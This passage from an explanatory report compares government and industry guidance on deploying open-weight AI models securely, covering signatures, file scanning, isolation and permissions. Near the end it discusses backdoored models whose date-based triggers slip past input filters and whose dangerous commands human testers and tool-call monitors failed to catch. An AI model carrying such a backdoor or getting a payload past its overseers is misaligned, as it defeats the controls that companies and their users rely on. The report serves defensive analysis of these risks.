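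The order matters because a behavioural test applies only to the file tested. If a distributor later substitutes another file, the results no longer describe what the company is running. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) argues for a similar priority in model documentation. It proposes a safety card that makes benchmarks optional but requires the publisher to disclose which earlier models influenced the new one.

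Recording an unsigned model as an open risk makes it safer only if the company acts on the entry. For example, the company could deny the model access to credentials until someone has traced the file to its publisher.

The two companies also recommend watching for changes to the repositories that distribute a model and for newly reported vulnerabilities. Retraining may take too long when a new threat appears, so they advise keeping controls that a company can update quickly, including input filters, access restrictions, rate limits and human oversight. The paper is the first in a series, and later ones will cover the systems and applications built around models.

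NVIDIA and Microsoft both have a commercial interest in open-weight models. NVIDIA sells the processors that run them and expects to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, while Microsoft offers them through its cloud. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that both companies signed a letter in July 2026 urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. Defense One (2026) notes that in 2024 Microsoft's chief executive had described proprietary models as critical to safety. This commercial interest is a reason to be cautious about the paper's broader premise that companies can manage the risks of open weights with suitable controls. It matters less for the advice on signatures, which anyone can assess from how signatures work.

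In December, NVIDIA released a set of tools called Model Risk Bench, developed with Microsoft and others. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026) reports that the tools combine the paper's list of risks with evaluations and further training to reduce those risks. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, uses the same list in a safety index that tests models on harmful and legitimate requests. This index can reveal weak safeguards but, like any benchmark, would miss a backdoor whose trigger is not in its tests.

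### Government guidance

The main early government document on running AI systems is *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, which the US National Security Agency issued in April 2024 with other agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. It advises organisations to run models inside hardened containers or virtual machines, monitor the network and configure firewalls with allow-lists. It presents these as existing security practices that organisations should apply to AI.

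The agencies recommend examining a third-party model's list of data sources when one is available. Many downloaded models come without such a list, and even a complete one would not reveal a few hundred poisoned documents on an otherwise reputable site. The guidance also suggests putting requirements for third-party data into contracts, which is practical for a company that commissions a model but not for one that downloads it from a stranger.

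Some of the advice is meant to protect the weights from attackers. The agencies recommend that only a few privileged users have access to the weights and that two people control that access together. RAND, a US research institute, similarly recommends isolating the storage that holds a model's weights to prevent theft and tampering. These measures could stop an employee from replacing a clean model with a backdoored one, but they would not protect the company from a model that already had a backdoor when it arrived.

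The advice on isolation needs to be extended for agents. The 2024 guidance covers the environment that runs the model, but an agent's commands may run elsewhere. The later guidance from CISA and five partner agencies covers agents directly, but standards for agents are still in development. In November 2026, Microsoft (2026) said it would expand its role in a NIST initiative on these standards.

### Where the recommendations come from

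The table compares the documents on four points and gives the basis for their advice.

| Point | Main advice | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | *Deploying AI Systems Securely*: examine data sources. Microsoft and NVIDIA: verify signatures and record unsigned models as an open risk | Signing comes from ordinary software security; the advice on data sources responds to a danger specific to trained models |
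| Scanning | NIST: scan model files, and develop new methods for poisoned models. Microsoft and NVIDIA: do not rely on behavioural tests to identify a file | File scanning comes from ordinary software security; experiments with backdoored models support the call for new methods |
| Isolation | *Deploying AI Systems Securely*: use hardened containers or virtual machines and allow-lists. NIST: limit the damage that a model's output can do | Ordinary software security |
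| Permissions | CISA and partners: use short-lived credentials and let designers decide which actions need approval. Microsoft and NVIDIA: restrict access and keep human oversight | Ordinary software security |

Advice borrowed from general software security can still be sound for AI models. A firewall blocks requests to unapproved addresses whether they come from a backdoored model, a virus or a programming mistake, and a hash comparison works the same way whatever the file contains.

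Signing transfers less well from software to models, because it normally works alongside other checks. A company that receives a signed program can often inspect the source code or wait for others to do so, and the supplier can fix a flaw once someone reports it. Inspection and repair work less well on a model's weights, so the publisher's honesty matters more for a model than for a program whose source code can be inspected.

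The advice on filters and human oversight applies least well to backdoors. An input filter can't remove a trigger that is an ordinary date, and most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a clearly dangerous command.

Researchers could test the remaining advice more directly by running the same backdoored agent in several copies of one deployment, each with a different control, and counting how often the payload succeeds. Pallakonda and colleagues measured how well a monitor recognised malicious tool calls, but did not compare it with a sandbox or narrower credentials.
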